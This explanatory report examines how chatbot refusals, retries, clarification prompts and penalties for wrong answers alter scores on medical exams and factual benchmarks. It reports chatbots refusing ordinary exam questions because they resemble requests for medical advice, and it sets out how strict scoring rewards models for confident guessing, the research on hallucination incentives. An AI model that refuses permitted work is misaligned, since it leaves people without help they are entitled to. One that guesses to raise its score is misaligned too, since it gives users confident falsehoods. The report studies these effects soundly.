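The test also shows why the refusal rate on the whole exam can't be used to predict the results of retries. Bard refused 13.7% of the questions at first. If every retry had carried the same independent risk of refusal, five retries would have left practically none of the 13 questions unanswered. Four remained unanswered, which would fit a risk of about 79% on each retry. Bard's refusals were concentrated on particular questions. Its attempts also weren't independent, because a typed request is a follow-up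 prompt, and the chat still contained Bard's earlier refusal.

GPT-4o's refusals in the 2024 brain-scan test looked much more random. In *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, a program sent each image in a new session and resent it up to twice if GPT-4o refused or did not answer in the required format. The reasons GPT-4o gave for refusing ranged from ethical objections to being unable to decide, and could change from one attempt to the next, even for the same image.

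The program sent 71,542 requests for 35,711 images. As calculated earlier, 15,819 of those requests failed on images that GPT-4o later answered. Each of these images had one or two failures before the answer, so between 7,910 and 15,819 images needed more than one attempt. GPT-4o must therefore have answered 28% to 50% of all the images on the first attempt, compared with 72% within three attempts.

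GPT-4o's strict accuracy at detecting disease was 53.5% when it was allowed up to three attempts. With only one attempt, and the same accuracy on the images it answered, its score would have been between 21% and 37%. Gemini and Grok never refused, so the extra attempts did not affect their scores.

The formula for retrying refusals fits these results fairly well. If GPT-4o had refused each request independently with a probability of 65%, it would have left 28% of the images unanswered after three attempts, which matches the actual result. The program would have sent an average of 2.08 requests per image, close to the actual 2.00. The difference from Bard may come from the fresh sessions, the models or the questions, but the two studies can't separate these causes.

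### Discarding refusals and taking a vote

In *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023) removed all refusals from the results. They tested GPT-4 on 340 questions from the 2022 exam in traditional Korean medicine. Sometimes it declined because it was not qualified to make a diagnosis, or because using a language model on a test would be academic misconduct. The researchers discarded these responses and resubmitted the question in a new session. If an evaluator keeps doing this until an answer arrives, k has no limit and a(1 − rᵏ) approaches a, so the final score does not reflect the refusals.

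Only refusals received this treatment, and GPT-4 did not lose a mark for refusing. When it discussed every option without choosing one, or said that more than one was correct, the researchers marked it wrong.

To measure average ability, they also typically asked each question five times and averaged the scores. For their highest result, they asked each question seven times and scored the most frequent answer, which raised accuracy from 63.65% to 66.18% on an exam with a pass mark of 60%.

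A vote can raise or lower the score on a question, depending on which answer is most common. If a chatbot choosing between two options picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of seven attempts will be right 71% of the time. At 40%, the vote will be right only 29% of the time. A user could also take a vote, since it doesn't require an answer key as pass@k does.

GPT-4 gave the same answer all seven times to half of the 340 questions. About 86% of those answers were right, so it answered roughly 147 questions, or 43% of the total, correctly every time. If its chance of answering correctly had been 63.65% on every question, it would have done this on only about 4% of them. It gave the same wrong answer every time on about 23 questions, where neither a vote nor a few more attempts would have been likely to help.

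### A disputed result from urology

In *New Artificial Intelligence ChatGPT Performs Poorly on the 2022 Self-assessment Study Program* (2023), Huynh, Bonebrake and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 135 questions that urologists use to check their own knowledge. They asked each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, and marked each response correct, incorrect or indeterminate. They regenerated indeterminate responses up to twice, but not incorrect ones.

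| Correct answers out of 135 | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| On the first output | 24 (17.8%) | 36 (26.7%) |
| Added by the second output | 8 | 1 |
| Added by the third output | 4 | 1 |
| Final total | 36 (26.7%) | 38 (28.1%) |

Regeneration raised ChatGPT's open-ended score from 17.8% to 26.7%. On first outputs, ChatGPT scored 8.9 points higher in the multiple-choice format than in the open-ended one, but after regeneration the gap was 1.5 points. Strict accuracy could not have fallen, because the researchers regenerated only responses that had earned no mark.

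Yet Huynh and colleagues write in their abstract that the "proportion of correct responses did not increase". Their own figures contradict this if the proportion is taken out of all 135 questions. In their summary for other urologists, *UPJ INSIGHT New Artificial Intelligence ChatGPT Performs Poorly* (2023), they write more cautiously that ChatGPT did not answer "substantially more questions correctly". That is fair for the multiple-choice questions but hard to defend for the open-ended ones, where a third of the final correct answers came from regeneration.

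By contrast, *ChatGPT flunks self-assessment test for urologists* (2023), from the journal's publisher, Wolters Kluwer, reports that accuracy fell on the questions for which ChatGPT had to regenerate its answers. That could be true even though the total rose, if ChatGPT got a smaller share of those questions right than of the rest.

The abstract reports 40 indeterminate open-ended responses, but it is unclear whether they were counted before or after regeneration. If before, ChatGPT eventually got 12 of the 40 right (30%), compared with 24 of the other 95 (25%), which would contradict the publisher. If after, at least 52 responses must have needed regeneration, and ChatGPT got at most 23% of those right and at least 29% of the others, which would support the publisher. Under either reading, regeneration added 12 correct answers that a single-attempt protocol would have left out.

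### Regenerating in the same chat

The formulas apply only if a new attempt does not depend on the last one. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) write in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* that the chatbot tends to change its answer deliberately when someone regenerates a response within a chat. They therefore avoided the regenerate button when they gave ChatGPT-4 a test of 26 multiple-choice physics questions about graphs of motion 60 times, and opened a new chat for each of the 1,560 attempts.

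They give no figures for this, and regenerate buttons may not all work that way. If the software also gives the model its first response, or an instruction to try something different, the second response is no longer an ordinary new draw. Users usually can't see whether the software does this.

A tendency to change answers would distort any test in which one success is enough. On a question with five options, a chatbot that knows nothing but never repeats an option has a 60% chance of answering correctly within three attempts and is certain to do so within five. If it guessed independently each time, the chances would be 49% and 67%. If the evaluator scored only the last response, the same tendency would turn every correct first answer into a wrong one on the second attempt.

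Even in separate chats, ChatGPT chose none of the options or said that none was right in 8% of the attempts. Polverini and Gregorcic counted these responses as incorrect. Almost all of them came from two questions, which accounted for 120 of the 1,560 attempts (7.7%), so ChatGPT must have failed to choose an answer nearly every time it was asked either one. A few retries would therefore have produced very few more answers, as with Bard's refusals in Antwerp.

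### Asking "Are you sure?"

A follow-up prompt can also be part of a fixed protocol. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots 119 official sample questions for the first part of the US medical licensing exam. After each first answer they asked "Are you sure?", and after the chatbot replied they asked again, whether or not the answer was right. They started a new chat for each question. They based each chatbot's main score on its first answers and reported the later answers separately.

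| Chatbot | Right at first | Right after one "Are you sure?" | Right after two | Corrected, first to third answer | Spoiled, first to third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Copilot | 101 | 100 | 107 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 85 | 86 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 491 | 489 | 498 | 10 | 3 |

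After the two follow-up prompts, the five chatbots together corrected ten wrong answers and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. This raised their combined score from 82.5% to 83.7% and did not change their ranking. Of the 104 answers that were wrong at the start, 23 were for image questions that DeepSeek could not process. The chatbots corrected about one in eight of the other 81.

Copilot accounted for six of the ten corrections, and its score rose from 84.9% to 89.9%. The whole gain came after the second "Are you sure?" prompt. After the first, Copilot had one fewer right answer than it started with, and the five chatbots together had two fewer, so a researcher who asked only once would have seen a slight drop in accuracy.

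The test has no comparison group of questions asked three times without the follow-up prompt, so it can't show whether the prompt's wording caused the corrections. El Natour and colleagues ran it in February and March 2025, and companies have since released newer models. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4 changed 32.2% of its answers, compared with one answer out of 119 in their own test. How often a chatbot changes its first answer evidently varies a lot between versions or test conditions.

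Asking chatbots to reconsider every answer made it possible to see whether some answers got worse. *Evaluating Chatbot responses to patient questions in the field of glaucoma*, an early test of ChatGPT, offered a chance to self-correct only for the seven responses out of 24 that three eye specialists had graded lowest. The mean grade for those seven rose from 2.96 to 3.58. Some rise was likely even without real improvement, because the researchers had selected the responses for their low grades, and a low grade is partly bad luck. The other 17 kept their original grades, so the test could not show how many good answers the same prompt would have made worse.

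## Can a clarification prompt turn a refusal into a correct answer?

Unlike an unchanged retry, a clarification prompt adds information about the question, such as the fact that it comes from an exam. This can get an answer from a chatbot that would refuse the original wording every time, but the answer may still be wrong.

Many medical exam questions describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis. Outside the exam, such a question looks much like a request for medical advice, so a chatbot may decline to answer because it is not a doctor. Adding to the prompt that the question is an exam item makes clear that nobody's treatment depends on the answer.

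A clarification prompt helps only when the model refused because it misinterpreted the request. If the model abstained because it lacked the answer, telling it that the question is from an exam does not supply the missing fact, and the model can only guess. The evaluator should record a safety block as a result rather than reword the prompt to avoid it.

### A second prompt for eye questions

*Comparison of Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT 4.0’s Performances* (Gill, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) used 260 questions from a question bank that US trainee eye doctors use to prepare for an annual exam. The researchers entered each question in a new chat, exactly as it appeared in the bank. Sometimes a chatbot replied that it could not diagnose medical conditions because it was not a licensed professional. The researchers recorded the refusal, then told the chatbot to pick a letter as if it were taking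 an exam.

| | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first prompt | 89.2% | 73.8% |
| Questions that needed a second prompt | 27 | 67 |
| Final score out of 259 | 148 (57.1%) | 121 (46.7%) |

These figures show that Gemini was more reluctant to answer than ChatGPT. The paper's discussion also describes it that way, but the methods section calls Gemini "less reluctant." The response rates correspond to 28 refusals out of 260 for ChatGPT and 68 for Gemini, each one more than the number of second prompts. The extra refusal is probably a video question that the researchers dropped.

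Gill and colleagues give only final scores, so the paper doesn't show how many of the clarified answers were right, but its counts do limit the possible first-response scores. If every question with a second prompt began as a refusal, ChatGPT's first responses alone would have earned between 121 and 148 marks, and Gemini's between 54 and 121. ChatGPT would therefore have tied with or beaten Gemini under a single-attempt protocol too.

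If the clarified answers were as accurate as the rest, ChatGPT would have scored about 51% without them and Gemini about 35%. Clarification would then have narrowed ChatGPT's lead from roughly 17 points to 10.

The study dates from 2024, and more recent chatbots seldom refuse exam questions, so clarification usually has little to recover.

### Answering more and scoring higher

Following each refusal with a clarification prompt raises strict accuracy by the share of questions refused, times the share of those refusals that become answers, times the accuracy of those answers. If a chatbot refuses 20% of an exam's questions, answers three-quarters of those after clarification and gets 40% of the new answers right, its response rate rises by 15 percentage points and its strict accuracy by 6.

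A 2024 test of GPT-4V shows a much larger change in both. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, gave it 52 multiple-choice questions, each with a microscope image of diseased tissue and ten possible diagnoses. They asked each question in two forms, one with the image alone and one that added short clinical context, such as the patient's age, sex, symptoms and scan findings. When GPT-4V refused, they sent the same query again, up to three attempts in total, and counted any remaining refusal as wrong.

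| | Image only | Image and clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 28 of 52 | 47 of 52 |
| Correct answers | 13 | 33 |
| Strict accuracy | 25.0% | 63.5% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 46.4% | 70.2% |

When GPT-4V was given only the image, it left 24 questions unanswered after three identical attempts. With the clinical context added, it left five unanswered, so the text evidently drew out answers that repetition alone did not.

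Strict accuracy rose by 38.5 points, but only part of that came from answering more often. If GPT-4V had answered 47 questions at its original accuracy of 46.4%, it would have scored 42.0%, a gain of 17 points. The rest came from better answers. (Doing the sum in the other order, with the improvement in accuracy first, attributes about 26 points to the higher response rate.)

The answers improved because the context added diagnostic information as well as clarifying the question. A pathologist wrote each summary knowing the correct diagnosis, and a patient's symptoms and scans help to rule diseases in or out. PathChat, Lu and colleagues' pathology model, also improved with the context, from 78.8% to 90.5% on the same questions. The test therefore shows that context can greatly reduce refusals, but not how GPT-4V would have scored if the researchers had added only a sentence about the purpose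 of the question.

### How accurate are the extra answers?

A direct test is to make a model answer the questions it first refused. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 models. In the first pass, each model could answer a factual question or return the word "UNANSWERED". In the second pass, the researchers repeated only the refused questions, using a fixed prompt that told the model to always give an answer. If it still declined, they marked the response wrong.

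The Refusal Index, calculated from these results, is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. An index of 1 would mean the model was always more likely to refuse the questions it was more likely to get wrong, and 0 would mean its refusals were unrelated to difficulty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 0.52, GPT-4.1 had 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 0.12.

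The paper's table of results lists the index but not the second-pass accuracy. Readers can estimate that accuracy from the index, the refusal rate and the answered-only accuracy. The calculation treats the tendencies to refuse and to err as two correlated normal distributions, as Pan and colleagues do. The last two columns below are estimates of this kind, based on rounded figures.

| Model | Refused at first | Strict accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | Accuracy on refused questions | Score with every question answered |
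|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 38% | 59% | about 36% | about 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | about 16% | about 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 19% | 32% | about 16% | about 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 32% | about 11% | about 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | about 20% | about 26% |

All five models did much worse on the questions they had refused than on those they chose to answer, so most of the answers added in the second pass were wrong. The second pass still changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest strict accuracy because it refused so often, but it matched Gemini 2.5 Flash once it had to answer everything.

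Its two accuracies also moved in opposite directions. Strict accuracy rose from 9% to about 26%, while answered-only accuracy fell from 58% to the same 26%, because no refusals were left to exclude. An evaluator could call the second pass a large improvement or a large decline, depending on which score they used.

Refused questions are not always so hard for a model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice items and gave them to GPT-4o, which got 63.7% right when it had to choose. The researchers then offered a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong.

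If GPT-4o knew the same answers in both rounds, about 337 of its 637 correct first-round answers were to questions on which it later abstained. That is 60% of the 566 abstentions, not far below its 69% accuracy on the questions it still answered. It seems to have declined many questions it would probably have got right because it needed high confidence to answer. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

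The multiple-choice options also helped. A random choice among four is right a quarter of the time, and some of the wrong options were easy to dismiss. For example, one question asked who had won an engineering award and listed "Golden Gate" as an option. A model that cannot recall a name may still recognise it in a list, so clarification is likely to earn more marks on a multiple-choice exam than on open questions, even if the model's knowledge is the same.

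All these refusals were abstentions that the researchers had invited. Pan and colleagues warn that their method may not apply to safety-based refusals. A chatbot that declines an easy question because it resembles a request for a diagnosis may still be able to answer it correctly. Bard, for example, got seven out of nine right on the Antwerp exam once it stopped refusing, although nine questions are too few to establish a rate. The accuracy of clarified answers depends on why the chatbot refused, and the two-pass method can measure that accuracy for any exam with an answer key.

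### When the chatbot asks for clarification

Sometimes a chatbot needs clarification before it can answer well. Suppose someone asks, "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" There are forts of that name in several places, so a sensible reply is "Which one do you mean?" A one-turn test that requires an answer gives that reply no credit, while a chatbot that picks one of the forts might be marked correct.

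*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark for this kind of exchange. Each item has an ambiguous question with at least two possible meanings, and the software selects one without telling the chatbot. The chatbot may ask up to five questions before it answers. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, plays the user and replies according to the selected meaning. The conversation counts as a success if the final answer fits that meaning.

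The benchmark also gives each conversation a reward of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, with deductions for every token the chatbot writes and for unhelpful questions. A chatbot that asks many questions can therefore succeed often and still get a low reward.

| Model | Successful conversations | Average questions asked | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
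| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 |

K2-V2 almost never asked the user a question. The software picks the intended meaning at random from at least two possibilities, so a model that answers immediately can expect to be right at most half the time. K2-V2 was right 39.1% of the time, which fits that limit. The other three models scored higher by finding out what the user meant.

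Gemini asked an average of 1.38 questions per conversation, with a maximum of five, so it must have asked something in more than a quarter of its conversations, and probably in most of them. A one-turn test that accepts only answers would have given all of those conversations a zero. Such a test could have ranked the model that handled ambiguity best below one that guessed.

A chatbot's request for more information matters more in tests that imitate patients than in licensing exams. Exams usually supply all the facts a candidate needs, but a person who asks about a headache or a missed tablet often leaves out something important. In their test of respiratory advice, Xiao and colleagues kept such requests as the chatbot's response. This approach treats a useful question much like an unhelpful one unless the marking guide separates them.

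### What clarification costs

Letting evaluators send a second message brings back human variation, because they have to decide what to write. For some images that Gemini refused, Gill and colleagues added a sentence about privacy to the standard prompt. When a chatbot ignored an image, they told it to use the picture. Another team with the same questions might have written something else or stopped after the first refusal.

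Small differences in such messages can have large effects. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied an extra message that came with a question and some neutral evidence. A confident statement attributed to the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 31.9 points. A message from a user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 points but hardly changed Gemma's. The speaker and the wording changed together, so the test can't separate their effects, but it shows how much an evaluator's choice of message could change a response rate.

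A chatbot's score also depends on how the evaluator answers its questions. Ta and colleagues repeated part of their test with a simulated user who gave vague replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash's success rate fell from 71.1% to 67.1% of conversations, and it asked nearly twice as many questions. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate stayed at about 77%. Evaluators who answer questions differently could therefore disagree about how close these models are.

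A comparison of prompts can also be confounded if a different person tests each one. In *Appraisal of ChatGPT's Aptitude for Medical Education*, one researcher gave ChatGPT-3.5 a lung medicine exam without any context, and a second researcher supplied context before asking the same questions. Any difference between the two sets of answers could come from the context, the researcher or chance.

Evaluators can remove most of this variation by following a script. Before the test, they decide which responses call for a clarification prompt, its exact wording, how often they may send it and whether it goes into the same chat, and they then apply these rules to every refusal by every chatbot. Pan and colleagues did this, using one second-pass prompt for all refused questions. They also limited the judgement needed to recognise a refusal by having software look first for the word "UNANSWERED" and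 an automated grader handle the remaining responses.

With a script of this kind, the evaluator still records the first response to each question, so the same test yields one score before clarification and another after it.

Other evaluators put the context into the first prompt. *Five advanced chatbots solving European Diploma in Radiology (EDiR) text-based questions* opened every prompt with a fixed line saying that this was a test question for radiologists. *Determining the reliability of Artificial Intelligence programs in medical faculty board exams* began each new chat with the same introduction, which said that an anatomy teacher was about to ask multiple-choice questions. With this approach, evaluators don't have to respond to refusals, and every question gets the same treatment. But they can't tell which questions the chatbot would have refused without the context.

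An opening line could also change answers that the chatbot would have given anyway, though this effect seems modest. Pan and colleagues tried four first-pass prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. When a model answered the same question under two of these prompts, both answers received the same mark more than 90% of the time, so the wording affected whether the model answered more than whether it was right.

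Even a fixed script can suit one chatbot better than another. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The instruction worked for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and on every question with the best one. Evaluators can check for such differences by trying several wordings of a clarification prompt on spare questions, then choosing one before the real test.

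## Does counting refusals as wrong reward guessing?

When a test gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, a chatbot that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing, and some guesses are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule helps explain why language models still produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Developers compare models by their scores on such tests, so a model that guesses looks better than one that abstains.

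Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that counting refusals as wrong rewards guessing in a test's scores. The evidence that this rule has made real chatbots guess more, which depends on how they are trained, is weaker.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Every abstention scores zero, and at least one possible response to the question scores one. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible responses, it must therefore give at least one of them some chance of being right. That response has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. The proof assumes that the model chooses its response using the scoring rule and only to maximize its expected score.

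The value of a guess depends on the question. On a four-option exam, a random guess earns a quarter of a mark on average. On a question about a stranger's birthday, a random date has about one chance in 365 of being right. A model that guessed on 1,000 such questions would get about three right and state about 997 false birthdays, yet it would still score higher on strict accuracy than a model that said "I don't know" every time.

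Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates shows that it was guessing. A single-attempt test would have recorded only one date, which on its own would look just like a remembered fact.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower grade than a response rated fair that contains false statements. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

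### Charging for wrong answers

An evaluator can remove the incentive by taking marks away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect this score from answering:

Expected score = p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is above zero, which happens when p is greater than k/(k + 1). With k = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With k = 4, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

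| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict accuracy) | Above 0% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Above 80% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which gives 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75%, their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want evaluators to state the threshold in the prompt. Some human exams have similarly told candidates about penalties for wrong answers in their instructions, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

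The penalty can change which chatbot comes first. In the invented 200-question exam used earlier, chatbot A got 136 questions right and 34 wrong and refused 30, while chatbot B got 146 right and 54 wrong.

| Penalty | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 1 | 51% | 46% |
| 4 | 0% | −35% |

B has 10 more right answers than A and 20 more wrong ones, so B scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half the credit for a right one (k < 0.5). Above k = 0.5, A scores higher. At k = 4, A does no better than a program that refuses every question, because A is right on 80% of the questions it answers, which is exactly the accuracy at which the penalties cancel the credit.

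### Scores that keep abstentions separate

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, released in 2024, has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its developers combined strict and answered-only accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + questions attempted)

The F-score reduces the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it. One more attempt, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so it raises the score on average whenever p is greater than F/2. Chatbot A has an F-score of 73.5%, just ahead of B's 73.0%, and could raise it by answering any question on which it is more than 37% sure. For a model with an F-score of 30%, any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right would raise the score on average.

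These measures can give very different scores for the same model. In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, with reasoning switched off and no sources to consult. The model got 28.6% right and declined 16.0%, so its answered-only accuracy was 34.0% and its F-score was about 31%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score about −27%, because it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

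AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge, uses a penalty of 1 in its main score:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark's developers first reported results in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026). A model's accuracy alone gives little idea of its index. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.6% of the questions right through its web interface in the Stanford comparison. Its index would be −76.8 if all its other responses were errors, or 11.6 if they were all abstentions.

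### A test with a penalty of 4

Do Rosario and colleagues mainly studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes relevant extracts to a model with the question. They tested three commercial RAG products on the SimpleQA Verified questions, three times each, and deducted 4 points for each wrong answer. They gave the products no information about the penalty, so the results describe how the products normally behave.

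The researchers had collected one web document per question. In 18 cases the document turned out not to contain the answer, and they kept these questions as "canaries". A product that relies only on its documents should decline to answer them, so the researchers counted any answer to a canary as wrong in the penalty score, even if it was true.

| System | Strict accuracy | Abstained | Answered-only accuracy | Canary attempts answered, out of 54 | Score at k = 4 |
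|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 | 0.793 |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – | −1.933 |

Gemini had the highest strict accuracy, but OpenAI's product had the highest score under scoring that deducted 4 points for each wrong answer. The gap between them narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0084, against a threshold of 0.0083). The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered and differed mostly in how often they declined.

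Much of the reordering depends on the canary rule as well as the penalty. Of Gemini's 53 canary answers, 33 were factually correct. If every product's correct canary answers had counted as correct, Gemini would have scored about 0.85 and OpenAI about 0.87, a gap one third the size of the published one. At k = 9 in the paper's results, CustomGPT.ai leads Gemini by 0.645 to 0.588. Without the canary rule, Gemini would stay ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.67.

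The rule suits a company that wants answers only from its own documents. A model's memory may be right about public facts but useless for a private contract, although the researchers did not test private documents. In a general knowledge exam, it would make no sense to mark a true answer wrong because of where it came from.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose, and they released their logs. Their company's product came last of the three at k = 4. After the test, they found that the OpenAI and Gemini products had received an instruction on how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's had not, so the abstention rates are not strictly comparable.

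### Does stating the penalty change the answers?

A penalty applied after the test can change a ranking but not the chatbots' answers. In *When AI models take the exam*, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025) stated the penalty in the prompt. In January and February 2025, they gave five chatbots the final exams of four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. Each question had four options, and a chatbot lost 0.25 marks for a wrong answer in two of the courses and 0.33 in the other two. The prompt also told the chatbot to omit an answer if unsure and asked it to maximise its score.

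All five chatbots answered every question and averaged 8.75 out of 10, compared with 5.76 for the students. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI o1.

The chatbots were right to answer despite the penalty, so their answers don't show that they ignored it. With a penalty of 0.25, answering is worthwhile above 20% confidence, and with a penalty of 0.33, above 24.8%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so even a chatbot that knew nothing would have gained slightly, on average, by guessing. Penalties of this size roughly cancel the benefit of blind guessing, but a candidate who can rule out even one option should still answer.

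A larger penalty would have been a real test of guessing. The lowest chatbot score, 7.46 for GPT-4o in respiratory medicine, corresponds to answering about 80% of questions correctly. With a penalty of k = 4, the same answers would have scored about zero, and omitting the doubtful ones could have raised the score considerably.

In November 2026, Moon tested higher thresholds in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main test used four families of small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at three stages of training each, or 12 versions in total. Moon asked them 1,000 short trivia questions, each with an added line telling the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold.

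The wording comes from a later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Under its rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. If t is 0.75, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure. A 3-point penalty for wrong answers creates the same incentive, but under this rule no score can be negative.

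Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to half of the questions. The table gives the average share of questions on which the 12 versions abstained.

| | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as the threshold rose, but when the threshold went from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 5.5 points without the extra line and by 0.8 points with it. The extra line had a far larger effect than the threshold, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Other wording also changed the rate. Abstention was 55% with a line that allowed "I don't know" but gave no threshold, and 9% when a request to keep the reply to a few words came before the 75% rule.

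The models declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the least consistent version did so on 40.1%. No fixed level of confidence can explain both decisions. Without the extra line, all 12 versions scored lower at the 75% threshold than they would have by declining every question.

One possible reason is that the models did not know how likely they were to be right. To check this, Moon gave the models their own earlier answers to 50 questions, each with a stated chance that it was correct and a threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where applying the rule perfectly would score 1 and ignoring the threshold would score 0.

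Larger models did better on that exercise. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the "I abstain" line. According to Moon, all four frontier models tested in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

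Stronger models therefore seem to respond to a stated rule in the right direction, but not by enough. A high abstention rate after the rule changes is weak evidence that the chatbot's abstentions depend on its confidence. It may be abstaining only because "I abstain" was an acceptable reply.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used graded questions to convert the response into a probability, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this kept 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. At 75%, it kept 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90%, it kept 4%, of which 89% were right. The method needs graded questions of the same kind. When Moon set it up on one collection of trivia and applied it to another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on every question.

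### Does the incentive reach training?

The experiments so far changed a prompt or a formula after the models had finished training, but the claim about hallucinations is that years of strict scoring have influenced how developers build models. Ravikumar separates three ways developers could reward guessing: training a model on a benchmark's questions and marks, choosing which model to release by its benchmark scores, and deciding how cautious a product should be. New scoring rules for public benchmarks would directly affect which models developers release. They would affect training only where developers train on the benchmark, and would not affect product decisions.

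A hospital team that tests a released chatbot on 50 questions can't have influenced how that chatbot learned to answer. Its scoring rule could affect later models only if developers paid attention to the result. The argument is much stronger for the leaderboards that companies cite when they release a model.

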